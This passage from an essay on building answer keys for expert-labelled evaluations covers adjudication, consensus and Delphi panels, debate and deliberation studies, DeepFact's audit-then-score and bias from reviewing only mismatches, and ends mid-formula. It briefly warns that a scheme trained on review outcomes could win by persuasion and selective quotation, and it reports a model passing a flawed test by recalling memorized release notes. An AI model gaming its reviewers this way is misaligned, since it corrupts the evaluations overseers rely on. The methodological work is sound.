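An adjudicator learns more if the experts record their evidence along with their labels. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes such a procedure for questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Two annotators answered each question from the patient's records. Where they differed, a senior haematologist saw both answers side by side with their supporting evidence and comments, then searched the same records and gave a final answer. The haematologist also classified the disagreements. In one category, both annotators were right but had answered at different levels of detail, which is a fault in the question.

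Adjudication takes a senior expert's time, and every panel member has to write down evidence while labelling. Researchers can save the senior expert for items that quicker methods don't settle. In one stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, a senior researcher decided only when three annotators gave three different labels, which happened on 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%).

The main danger is that the answer key reflects one adjudicator's blind spots. Adjudicators may also defer to a more eminent colleague if they know who gave each label, or give too much weight to the argument they read first. The experimenter can hide the names and the vote count and randomize the order of the arguments. In *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with images, a senior expert could keep an annotation, accept a revision or rewrite it. Each week, senior reviewers who did not know who the original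 annotators were checked a random 5% of the work.

### The panel discusses until it agrees

In a consensus discussion, the experts first label everything alone, then go through the disputed items together until they all accept one label. They can point to evidence that the others overlooked, answer objections, and discover that a colleague read the question differently. A senior reviewer who has only two written arguments can do only some of this.

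Discussion takes a lot of expert time. If each claim takes ten minutes, five experts would spend about 26 combined hours discussing the 31 or so claims that split three to two, and about 91 hours discussing every claim with any dissent.

It is also hard to tell afterwards why the experts agreed. A junior member may have deferred to a senior one, or the last person to hold out may have given in to end the discussion. *Utilizing a digital swarm intelligence platform to improve consensus among radiologists* (2021) notes that earlier medical studies of interactive group decisions reported interpersonal bias as a limitation. The experimenter can limit these problems by letting the panel record "no agreement" and asking each expert for a private final label after the discussion.

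### Experts revise anonymously in rounds

The Delphi method is meant to let experts exchange reasons without being influenced by rank. Experts answer privately, see one another's answers and reasons without names, and revise their own answers over several rounds. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) used a similar method in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*. Three radiologists labelled each chest X-ray alone, then took turns, in random order, relabelling and commenting on the disputed ones through a website that hid their identities. They resolved 88% of disagreements within two rounds.

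The panel doesn't have to find a time when everyone is free, but each expert has to do another reading in every round. Experts can still anchor on the first answers they see, move towards an anonymous majority, or agree because they are tired of the rounds. A more specific form may reduce the fatigue. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, panels that used a rubric based on image features needed fewer rounds than panels that used the same online tool without the rubric. Both kinds of panel agreed closely with a panel that had met in person, with weighted kappas between 0.92 and 0.96.

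### What a majority of eye specialists missed

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018) measured how much discussion changes an answer key. Three retina specialists independently graded photographs on a five-step scale for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

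The consensus differed from the earlier majority grade on 113 of 1,813 images, and was more severe on 97 and less severe on 16. By the consensus grades, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. The majority had missed 25 of them (11.9%), and individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26%.

Krause and colleagues also had a retina specialist examine 193 images on which a majority of three general ophthalmologists differed from the consensus. More than half of these differences came from mistakes that a colleague can point out. In 36% of the images, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Another 20% were disputes about whether a mark was a defect in the image, such as one caused by dust on the lens.

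The discussions also showed that the specialists had been using different standards. For a related condition, macular edema, some had been counting deposits up to twice as far from the centre of the retina as intended. A vote would have mixed the two standards without anyone noticing.

The researchers then scored three versions of an algorithm against both keys. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the algorithm gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen image without the disease. These are the figures for moderate or worse disease:

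| Algorithm | AUC against the majority | AUC against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original, with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Changing the key lowered the original algorithm's score by 0.010 but didn't change the final algorithm's score. The rise from 0.942 to 0.986 in the right-hand column came from improving the algorithm, not the key. But the same improvement looked smaller against the majority, at 0.034 instead of 0.044.

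The majority key almost hid an improvement in detecting mild or worse disease. Sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by less than 0.01 against the majority. This is probably because sharper images help an algorithm find the tiny lesions that a majority of specialists tends to miss, so many of its new detections counted as errors under the majority key.

The same three specialists produced both keys, and no separate eye examination confirmed the consensus. The 11.9% is therefore the share of cases on which the specialists' final view differed from their first majority, although the reasons they gave suggest that the changes were corrections. They also discussed only the images they had disagreed on, so any mistake all three made at the start stayed in the key. In the earlier example where the whole panel is wrong on 10% of claims, even perfect adjudication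 of every disputed claim would leave the key 90% accurate.

### Discussion compared with voting

Krause and colleagues' specialists both re-examined the disputed images and discussed them, so the second look alone might have caught some of the misses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of discussion, though with laypeople instead of experts. Participants chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a debate between two AI models, and chose again. Some then discussed the question in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes.

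In the discussion groups, reading the debate raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. Accuracy after the discussion was 62.2%, so talking added nothing measurable. Carro and colleagues also calculated what the groups would have decided by voting after reading the debate. A simple vote would have been right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%.

They conclude that voting produced the largest gains, because these figures started from 43.1% and 45.8%. That comparison is weak because the voting figures come from a reanalysis and count group decisions, while the discussion figures count individuals, and the starting points differ. The final scores are close, so it is safer to conclude that a short discussion did no better than a vote. The participants had all read the same debate, so they may have had little new to tell one another, whereas Krause and colleagues' specialists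 could point to a lesion.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) found that when small groups discussed their estimates and agreed on one, the group's answer was more accurate than the results of rules for combining the estimates they had made alone. Participants reported sharing arguments and reasoning.

Groups of AI models also give mixed results. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), the consensus of three models had lower error than the average of their first ratings. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most of the improvement came from pooling independent judgements. Deliberation did better than simple pooling in four of six panels and worse in two.

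In Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of three copies of one model, a copy in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time during open discussion and 54% of the time when the panel had to reach consensus. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels that began with a correct majority got worse. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed without having to agree.

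### When two expert models disagree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared joint deliberation with debate. They gave hard multiple-choice questions to two pairs of AI models that newer ones have since surpassed, and kept 620 questions on which exactly one model of the pair was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for up to five turns. In the joint deliberations, the models looked for the premise or step that caused their disagreement, and after each exchange could keep their answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker model then read the debate or deliberation and chose an answer.

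The weak judge's accuracy, averaged over twelve combinations of models and question sets, was 57.0% when it read independent arguments from both models. Deliberation raised this average to 62.1%, and adversarial debate lowered it to 49.2%.

But the stronger model in each pair had answered 64.6% of the same questions correctly before any exchange. An experimenter who knew which model was stronger would have done better, on average, by ignoring the deliberation. Deliberation reached 67.6% against the stronger model's 64.9% for one pair, but only 56.5% against 64.4% for the other, so it often lost correct answers that the stronger model had started with.

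The models ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Most of the errors were therefore what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which both models settle on the wrong answer. An experimenter who accepts whatever a human panel agrees on is exposed to the same kind of error.

The size of the improvement probably doesn't carry over to people. The models had no reputation to protect and never got tired. One of them, GPT-4o, switched to the other model's answer in 86% of its recorded choices, which would be strange for a human expert. The experiment also left out questions on which both models were wrong, and an experimenter with a human panel can't remove those in advance. The advice to look for the exact point of disagreement, which takes little effort, does apply to human panels, and so does the warning that agreement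 reached through discussion can be wrong.

### Whether an adjudicator is one more opinion

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* that an adjudicator's label should not be treated as the truth. If two doctors disagree and a third decides, a different third doctor might have decided the other way. They would count the third doctor's label as another expert's opinion, which makes agreement on the case two out of three, not 100%. In the German mammography data they analyse, this applies to 15,834 of 201,079 cases.

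The objection is correct for a third expert who votes without seeing the others' answers. But Elangovan and colleagues assume in their model that experts don't influence each other's answers, and most adjudication is designed to let them do so. In one of Duggan and colleagues' cases, most of a panel thought the heart was not enlarged until the dissenter compared its width with the chest's. The measurement convinced the others, and would probably have convinced different radiologists too. In another case, two panels discussed whether an X-ray showed a collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions, so the label depended on who was on the panel.

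To find out which kind of case is typical, the experimenter can have a second adjudicator independently decide a random sample of the disputed items. If adjudication brings in evidence that settles the question, the two adjudicators should agree much more often than two ordinary experts would. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text from chatbots, notes that researchers usually adjudicate only once and treat the result as final. In that study, some items went to two adjudicators.

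Duggan and colleagues effectively ran this test on whole panels. Two separate panels of three radiologists labelled the same 1,100 X-rays (17 of which the researchers later excluded), first alone and then after discussion. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between individuals from different panels, and between the panels themselves:

| Finding | Two individuals | Two majority votes | Two panels after discussion |
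|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Discussion clearly helped with fractures, which a radiologist can easily miss but usually accepts once a colleague points to the break. It also helped with fluid in the lungs. It changed little for the other four findings, and Elangovan and colleagues' objection still applies. Each panel had resolved most of its own disagreements, but one still reported 25 to 66 more positive cases than the other for every finding except fractures. Even for fractures, a simple rule worked as well as discussion: counting a fracture as present if any of the three radiologists had seen one gave an alpha of 0.75.

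In the running example, the experimenter would give two adjudicators the claims on which the experts split three to two. Each adjudicator would see the documents and the experts' written arguments, but not the experts' names, the vote counts or the other adjudicator's decisions. The experimenter would also ask two new experts to label the same claims without seeing the arguments. The original panel's agreement on these claims can't be used for comparison, because the experimenter chose the claims on which the panel disagreed.

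Suppose the adjudicators agree on 28 of 31 claims and the new experts on 23. This suggests that the arguments help, but the 95% interval for the adjudicators' agreement runs from about 75% to 97%. The experimenter would need to include some claims with a lone dissenter, or write more claims, to be confident that the arguments help.

The adjudicators must also be independent of each other. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, two graders reached kappas of about 0.9 on severity after eight meetings in which one senior specialist settled their differences. They may have become more accurate, or may only have learned that specialist's standard. Two independent adjudicators can still make the same mistake if both accept the same weak argument, so it helps to include a few items with known answers.

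### When to adjudicate, vote or leave a claim open

Adjudication is worth doing when someone can point to evidence that the others may have missed, or when the experts are applying different standards. When only one expert dissents, the experimenter can first ask that expert for evidence and reopen the claim only if there is some. If experts make mistakes independently, a four-to-one majority is right 99.5% of the time, so reviewing all 78 such claims would correct less than one label on average.

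The benefit of adjudicating three-to-two splits depends on how many there are and how often the majority is wrong. With 31 splits and a majority that is right 85% of the time, an adjudicator who is right 95% of the time would produce a net gain of about three correct labels. With 80 splits and a majority that is right 60% of the time, the same adjudicator would produce a net gain of about 28 and raise key accuracy by 14 percentage points.

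If the repeat test shows that adjudicators agree no more often than new experts do, the experimenter should collect more blind labels and take a vote, because another blind label is cheaper than another meeting. Voting makes sense only where a claim has a correct label that experts sometimes miss. When adjudicators have the same documents, the same standard and each other's reasons, and still disagree, more votes will show only which reading is more popular.

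The key should then record the claim as "not settled", with the reasons on each side, and do the same if the documents don't contain enough to decide. These claims should stay in the dataset so that readers can see how many there were. *SafeTutors* followed a similar rule for 57 questions that had received conflicting labels at different stages. Its senior researcher removed the 21 that were badly written and flagged but kept the other 36, which were valid but ambiguous.

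## What to do when the scheme contradicts the panel

Once the answer key is final, the experimenter scores the scheme against it. Suppose the scheme agrees with the panel on 176 of the 200 claims, so its measured accuracy is 88%. The panel is probably wrong on some of the other 24. Reviewing them can correct the key and show what kinds of mistakes the scheme makes. But if the experimenter corrects only the labels that the scheme contradicted and then scores the scheme again, the new score will usually overestimate its accuracy.

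### What a mismatch can mean

The simplest explanation is that the scheme is wrong. It may have missed a table in an appendix, or answered every sub-question correctly but combined the answers badly. Other possible explanations are that the panel is wrong, that the claim has two reasonable readings, or that the scheme and the panel relied on different evidence.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran an AI fact-checker on three existing sets of labelled claims and examined cases where it contradicted the labels. One claim labelled true was that an in-memory database does not save data to disk. Many such databases do, so the label was wrong. Another was that Lawson was first established in 1975. This is true of the Japanese company, but the brand began with an American dairy store in 1939, and the claim doesn't specify which it means.

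The fact-checker disagreed with the label on the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The label was based on a study that found no increase, while the fact-checker relied on newer research with longer follow-up, which found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Both findings could be right, because cardiovascular disease includes conditions less serious than the events in the claim.

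The experimenter should record the cause of each mismatch, because the remedies differ. A wrong label needs correcting in the next version of the key. An ambiguous claim needs rewriting, and until then neither answer should count as a mistake. If the scheme and the experts used different evidence, the experimenter has to decide which documents count. In the running example they have the same documents, so this should happen only if the scheme searched elsewhere or an expert relied on background knowledge.

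### Finding the sub-question on which they differ

A decomposition scheme records its sub-questions and answers, which can narrow a dispute about a whole claim to one small point. The panel labelled only whole claims, so to find that point the experimenter has to ask one or two experts the same sub-questions, without showing them the scheme's answers.

One of Huang and colleagues' test sentences shows how this works. An AI-written report described a study of 245 people learning a language with the app Duolingo, in which persistence was among the factors associated with better listening scores. The researchers deliberately altered the sentence to say that persistence was the primary factor and that motivation and age had little influence. Suppose a scheme marks the altered sentence "not supported" and an expert marks it "supported". The sub-questions might be:

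| Sub-question | Scheme | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Did the study test the listening of 245 learners? | Yes | Yes |
| Was persistence associated with better scores? | Yes | Yes |
| Was persistence the primary factor? | No | Yes |
| Did motivation and age have little influence? | No | Not checked |

A reviewer can now settle the dispute by reading what the study reports about motivation and age, without checking the whole sentence again.

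Sometimes the expert and the scheme give the same answer to every sub-question but reach different verdicts on the claim. They may be combining the answers by different rules. Huang and colleagues count a sentence as contradicted if a reliable source contradicts any part of it, but an expert without that instruction might accept a sentence that is mostly right. The sub-questions may also leave out something relevant to the claim, as they did in Ought's film-review example.

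The reviewer should therefore check that the sub-questions cover the whole claim before looking at the answers. If a scheme has no sub-questions about motivation and age, all its answers can be correct and its conclusion still wrong. Splitting a sentence can also change its meaning, which is partly why Huang and colleagues labeled whole sentences.

### How to review mismatches without favouring either side

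Reviewers who know which answer came from the experts may defer to them, and reviewers who wrote the key may defend it. The following procedure reduces both problems:

1. Save the original key, the scheme's answers and the original score before the review begins.
2. Present the case for each label in the same format, with the relevant passages and a sentence or two connecting them to the claim. Hide which case came from the scheme, and randomise the order.
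3. Give both cases to at least two reviewers who neither labelled nor adjudicated the claims, and who work separately.
4. Ask the reviewers to look up the passages in the documents, because a quotation can leave out the sentence that reverses its meaning.
5. Let them answer "supported", "not supported" or "undecidable". If they choose "undecidable", ask whether the claim is ambiguous or the evidence is insufficient.
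6. Mix in some claims on which the scheme and the panel agree, with a case that someone has written for the opposite label. The reviewers then can't assume that every claim in front of them is a mismatch.

Having the same person rewrite both cases helps hide their sources. A language model may write three polished paragraphs where an expert wrote "see p. 14", and a reviewer will quickly learn to tell them apart.

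Independent reviewers may know less about the subject than the panel does. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators whose speciality differed even slightly from the topic often deferred to the first annotator, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. If nobody outside the panel has the right expertise, an expert who did not label the disputed claim is a better reviewer than one who did. The expert who labelled it can still explain their reasoning, as long as someone else makes the decision.

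At ten minutes per claim, two reviewers would need about eight hours between them for the 24 mismatches. Adding 44 of the agreed claims would bring the total to about 23 hours.

### DeepFact and audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues tested whether experts are better at reviewing a system's challenges than at labelling claims from scratch. They used "deep research reports", long literature surveys written by AI systems, in which checking a single claim can take hours. The experts were PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Each had published in the area and wrote the research questions that the reports answered. Each expert then chose the three finished reports they felt most confident checking.

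The researchers hid 143 known-answer claims among the 621 claims in the test set. They had introduced an error into 120 of these, for example by swapping two citations or by changing "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to "one in every 300". The other 23 were narrow claims that the cited source supported. The experts knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

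Working alone, the experts were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims. They then went through three rounds of what Huang and colleagues call audit-then-score. In each round, an AI agent gave a verdict and its reasons. Where the verdict contradicted the current label, the expert compared the agent's case with the case for the label, and changed the label if the agent's was stronger. The researchers scored the agent only after this review. The agents became stronger with each round, and the labels' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

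Huang and colleagues also counted how often the agent changed the experts' minds. Their percentages fit the first round of auditing, and the numbers of claims follow from them:

| Expert before | Agent | Expert after | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
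| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

Correct verdicts from the agent led the experts to fix 22.4% of the labels, and mistaken ones led them to change 2.8% from right to wrong. When only the agent was right, the experts accepted its answer on 32 of 40 claims (80%). When only the expert was right, they gave up the correct answer on 4 of 23 (17%). The experts' final labels were more accurate than both their own first labels and the agent's verdicts, which were right on 72.7% of the hidden claims. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a plain-language account of the project, attributes the improvement to the easier task. An auditor can compare two finished cases instead of having to find the evidence from scratch.

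The three audits also took less expert time than the original labelling, with 34.5% of the experts' time on the test set compared with 65.5%. The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert time, including in-house work. The number of claims that needed an expert fell from 621 to 361, 247 and then 182, and the time per claim fell too. In a replay of the data that audited only three-quarters of the disagreements in each round, the final accuracy was 89.5%, almost as high as with a full audit.

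### What the DeepFact result leaves open

The mix of hidden claims makes the 90.9% hard to interpret. Because 120 of the 143 were altered to be false, someone who marked every claim "unsupported" would have scored 83.9%, far above the unaided experts. Some of the improvement could therefore come from experts becoming more suspicious. For example, experts who were right on 114 of the 120 altered claims but only 16 of the 23 genuine ones would score 90.9%. Without the altered claims, however, only 27% of the test claims were unsupported, and on that mixture the same experts would be right about 76% of the time. The overall accuracy doesn't show whether this happened, so an experimenter who uses hidden claims should report accuracy on altered and genuine claims separately.

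The experts also saw the same claims again in every round, and some would probably have found mistakes on a second reading without an agent's help. A comparison group that reread the claims alone would have shown how much of the first 20-point improvement came from the agent, but the study had none.

Each expert audited their own labels, which may be why the experts rejected eight correct challenges in the first round. Reviewers with no stake in the labels might have accepted more of those challenges, if they knew the subject well enough. There were also few experts. Fifteen test reports at three per expert implies five people, each the only judge of their own reports. Huang and colleagues allowed for differences between reports when calculating their margins of error, and the improvement from the second audit to the third was still statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 1.4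 to 7.9 points.

The study gives good evidence that experts can use a system's evidence to correct many of their own mistakes. It gives weaker evidence about how accurate the labels on ordinary claims became, because nobody knew the correct answers for those claims.

### When a persuasive system can rewrite the key

A scheme that can challenge the answer key can raise its score by being right or by convincing the reviewers that it is right. Whether its challenges improve the key depends on how often the reviewers accept correct challenges and how often they accept incorrect ones.

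Suppose the reviewers of the 24 mismatches accept 80% of the scheme's correct challenges and 17% of its wrong ones, as the experts did in the first DeepFact audit. The key then becomes more accurate if the scheme is right on at least 5 of the 24. If a more persuasive scheme gets reviewers to accept 60% of its wrong challenges, and they still accept 80% of its correct ones, it has to be right on at least 11.

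The scheme's score rises whether or not the scheme is right. If it were wrong on all 24 claims, a 60% success rate would still get about 14 of them decided in its favor, raising its measured accuracy from 88% to 95%. The experimenter would see the higher score but not the 14 or so new errors in the answer key.

Repeated challenges make it more likely that reviewers will overturn a correct label. If a wrong challenge has a 17% chance of success and reviewers decide independently each time, a correct label challenged in three rounds has a 43% chance of being overturned at least once. The labels in Huang and colleagues' experiment became more accurate in every round, so this was not a serious problem there. But they had built their agents to check facts. A developer who trained a scheme on the outcomes of reviews would reward it for whatever convinces reviewers, including confident language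 and selective quotation.

The experimenter can measure how easily reviewers are talked out of a correct label by giving them a few correctly labeled claims, each with the most persuasive case against the label that a person or model can write. If reviewers often abandon the correct label, their decisions on the real mismatches deserve little trust. It also helps to give reviewers a case for the panel's label that is as thorough as the scheme's case against it. Otherwise, they may prefer the scheme's answer because its argument is more detailed.

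Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates could adapt the labels to a system's style of reasoning. They monitor accuracy on the hidden claims and plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels. They also tried accepting a change only when a human and an AI auditor both agreed. This raised accuracy slightly in the second audit and lowered it slightly in the third, so it offered no clear protection.

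A comparison between systems can also be unfair when only one of them has challenged the key. DeepFact-Eval, the fact-checker that Huang and colleagues developed, supplied the challenges in the second and third audits. It then scored 83.4% against the revised labels, while GPT-Researcher, an existing research tool adapted to check claims, scored 69.1%. The audits did not use GPT-Researcher to challenge labels, so some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the key that a review would have corrected. Part of the 14-point difference may therefore come from the audit procedure. A fairer comparison would review every system's mismatches with the key, or score all the systems on new claims whose labels none of them had challenged.

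### Why reviewing only the mismatches inflates the score

Medical researchers had the same problem with DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia. The established method, growing the bacteria in a laboratory culture, misses some infections, so a real infection that only the new test found counted as a false positive. Many researchers therefore ran a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed, and corrected the culture result if the third test contradicted it. They called this discrepant analysis.

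Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, argued that the resulting estimates are too high, even if the third test is perfect. Researchers use the third test only on samples where the new test and the culture disagree, so it can turn an apparent error of the new test into a success, but it can't catch the samples that both got wrong.

In the running example, suppose the reviewers favour the scheme on 14 of the 24 mismatches and the panel on 10. If the experimenter changes those 14 labels, the scheme matches the key on 176 + 14 = 190 of the 200 claims, and its score rises from 88% to 95%. This assumes that all 176 agreed labels are correct.

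The experimenter tests the assumption by giving reviewers 44 of the agreed claims, chosen at random. They find that 3 of the labels are wrong. The sample is a quarter of the agreed claims, so about 12 of the 176 are probably wrong in total, and the estimates become:

| | Claims | Scheme right | Panel right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree and are right (estimated) | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| They agree and are wrong (estimated) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
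| They differ and review favours the scheme | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| They differ and review favours the panel | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 178 (89%) | 174 (87%) |

The scheme's estimated accuracy is 89%, so the original score of 88% was much closer than the revised score of 95%. The original score was close because the 14 claims on which the scheme lost credit nearly balanced the 12 on which it gained credit for repeating the panel's mistakes. The revised score is closer to the truth only if the number of wrong labels among the agreed claims is less than half the number of disagreements resolved in the scheme's favor, which here means fewer than 7. Defenders of discrepant analysis claimed that some of its estimates are typically less biased than those based on culture alone. *Discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1999) disputed this. Either side can be right in a particular case, depending on the number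 of shared errors, which can be found only by auditing the agreed results.

The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, gives an example in its guidance on diagnostic studies. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people. On the other 9, a reference test, treated as the truth, matches the new test 8 times. Counting those 8 as agreements raises the new test's agreement with the older one from 95.9% to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong on 7 of the 211 people, so the new test is right on only 96.4% of all 220.

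The effect is much larger among people with the disease. According to the revised results, the new test detects 45 of 46 people with the disease, or 98%. In fact, 51 people have the disease and the new test detects 44, or 86%. The older test also missed six of the seven patients the new test missed, and the review never examined those six.

The FDA also points out that settling the mismatches by coin toss would increase the apparent agreement. In the running example, coin tosses would settle about 12 of the 24 claims in the scheme's favor and raise its score to 94%. The reviewers' careful work raised it to 95%, so coin tosses would have produced almost all of that increase without anyone reading the documents.

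Medical studies still handle these results in different ways. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested 62 mismatches, left 34 of them unresolved and reported higher agreement afterwards. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* published its retest findings but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance. An oversight experiment should also publish its findings from rechecking contradictions, but it should not use them to recalculate the scheme's accuracy unless it also audits the claims on which the scheme and the panel agree.

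### What the mismatches can show

With only two labels, the scheme and the panel are either both right or both wrong on every claim where they agree, so any difference in their number of correct answers comes from the claims where they disagree. If the reviewers are right, the scheme has four more correct answers than the panel, a lead of 2 percentage points, however many of the agreed labels are wrong.

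On a single set of cases, the difference in overall accuracy between two tests depends only on their mismatches. The FDA's warning that mismatches can show which test is right more often, but not how much more, is therefore too strong for overall accuracy. It is correct for the proportion of sick people that each test detects, and for the relative number of errors. For example, if none of the agreed labels are wrong, the scheme makes 29% fewer errors than the panel (10 versus 14). If 12 are wrong, it makes 15% fewer (22 versus 26).

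The audit gives only a rough estimate of how good either the scheme or the panel is. With 3 errors in a sample of 44, the 95% interval for the number of wrong labels among the 176 is about 4 to 30, so the scheme's accuracy could be between 80% and 93%. A larger sample would narrow the range, and auditing all 176 claims would remove the sampling error. If "not supported" is rare, the experimenter should sample each label separately, because otherwise the audit might include very few claims with that label.

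The 14 to 10 lead is also inconclusive. If the scheme and the panel were equally likely to win each mismatch, a split at least this uneven would happen about 54% of the time. The scheme would have to win at least 18 of the 24 mismatches for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

All of this assumes that the reviewers are right. The FDA accepts only a reference test for settling mismatches, because a resolver that makes errors may reveal little or nothing. Expert reviewers rarely meet that standard. Occasional random mistakes by reviewers will tend to move the result towards a tie between the scheme and the panel. A mistaken belief that reviewers share with the panel would bias the result towards the panel, and would also hide mistakes in claims on which the scheme and the panel agree.

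### DeepFact's corrected scores

Huang and colleagues also reviewed cases in older datasets where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the label, and reported much higher scores afterwards. The system matched the label on 159 of 188 claims (84.6%) from SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with paper abstracts. After the review, they estimated its accuracy at 94.7%.

A first check found that the dataset's evidence didn't support its own label in 12 of the 29 mismatches. One of these labels accepted the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing association for common variants of the gene, but a rare mutation was more frequent in patients than in other people, so the claim went further than the evidence. For the other 17 mismatches, experts compared the two explanations without knowing which was the system's. They couldn't decide on 7,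 preferred the dataset's explanation on 6 and the system's on 4.

The corrected score depends on how one counts these results:

| Mismatches counted as correct for the system | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 84.6% |
| The 4 that experts decided in its favour | 86.7% |
| Those 4 and the 12 with faulty evidence | 93.1% |
| Those 16 and 40% of the 7 undecided | 94.7% |

Most of the increase comes from the 12 claims with faulty evidence. An abstract that fails to support a label doesn't prove that the opposite label is right, so giving the system credit for all 12 is generous. The final step assumes that the system would have been judged right on 40% of the undecided claims, the same share as for the claims the experts could decide. A range would be clearer, from 93.1% if all seven undecided claims count against the system to 96.8% if they all count in its favour. The FDA mentions a similar pair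 of figures as one option for medical tests with unclear results, though it may not suit every study.

Nobody checked the 159 claims on which the system and SciFact agreed. If they contained errors at the same rate as the 44 audited claims in the running example, about 11 would be wrong, and the estimate would fall from 94.7% to about 89%. The review does show that SciFact contains faulty labels, but the 94.7% is better treated as an optimistic estimate, especially since the experts preferred the dataset's explanation more often than the system's in blind comparisons.

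The reviews of the other two datasets were less independent. On Factcheck-Bench, where the estimate rose from 82% to 93%, the system's own developers judged the disputed claims, although they did not see the labels. On ExpertQA, experts who saw neither answer agreed with the system on 28 of 30 disputed claims. But they could use language models, which might make the same mistakes as the system under test.

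### The SWE-bench Verified audit

The answer key for a programming task is usually a set of automated tests, which can be wrong much as an expert's label can. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. A model has to change the code to fix each problem, and its answer counts as correct only if the code then passes every test. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

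OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a further audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. For example, the tests for one problem required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. A further 5.1% had other faults.

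The audit found faults that three earlier reviewers had missed, which shows the value of reviewing mismatches. But the 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 often failed, which OpenAI chose because a faulty test was one possible reason for the failure. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If a correct solution always failed on those 82 and always passed on the rest, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so models could have improved by only 2.7 percentage points.

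The 16.4% is a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362 problems. An audit of failures can find tests that reject correct solutions, but it is poorly suited to finding tests that accept incorrect ones, because those tests make a model look successful and the problem is then less likely to be audited. Such tests correspond to claims on which the scheme and the panel agree and are both wrong.

A model can also pass a faulty test because it has seen the answer, much as a scheme can agree with the panel by repeating the panel's mistakes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. One of them required the parameter `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

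OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems. That is a share of the whole public set, so it should be compared with the figure of at least 16.4% for the whole of SWE-bench Verified, not with the 59.4%. To find out how many faults remain in either set, reviewers would also have to check whether the accepted solutions really work in a random sample of the problems that models solve.

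## How to show that a scheme is more accurate than the experts

Reviewers who settle mismatches are usually experts too, so they may share the panel's mistakes. Xu and colleagues devised a test that needs no judgements beyond the existing labels. It sets an upper limit on the average expert's accuracy and a lower limit on the scheme's. If the scheme's lower limit is above the experts' upper limit, the scheme is more accurate than the average expert. The test needs many claims, and it can't show that a scheme beats the panel's combined key. The experimenter needs evidence from outside the panel to show that.

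### Two limits from the labels alone

The upper limit is the square root of the experts' average agreement, counting each expert as agreeing perfectly with themselves. For K experts whose pairwise agreement averages A, it is:

√((1 + (K − 1)A) / K)

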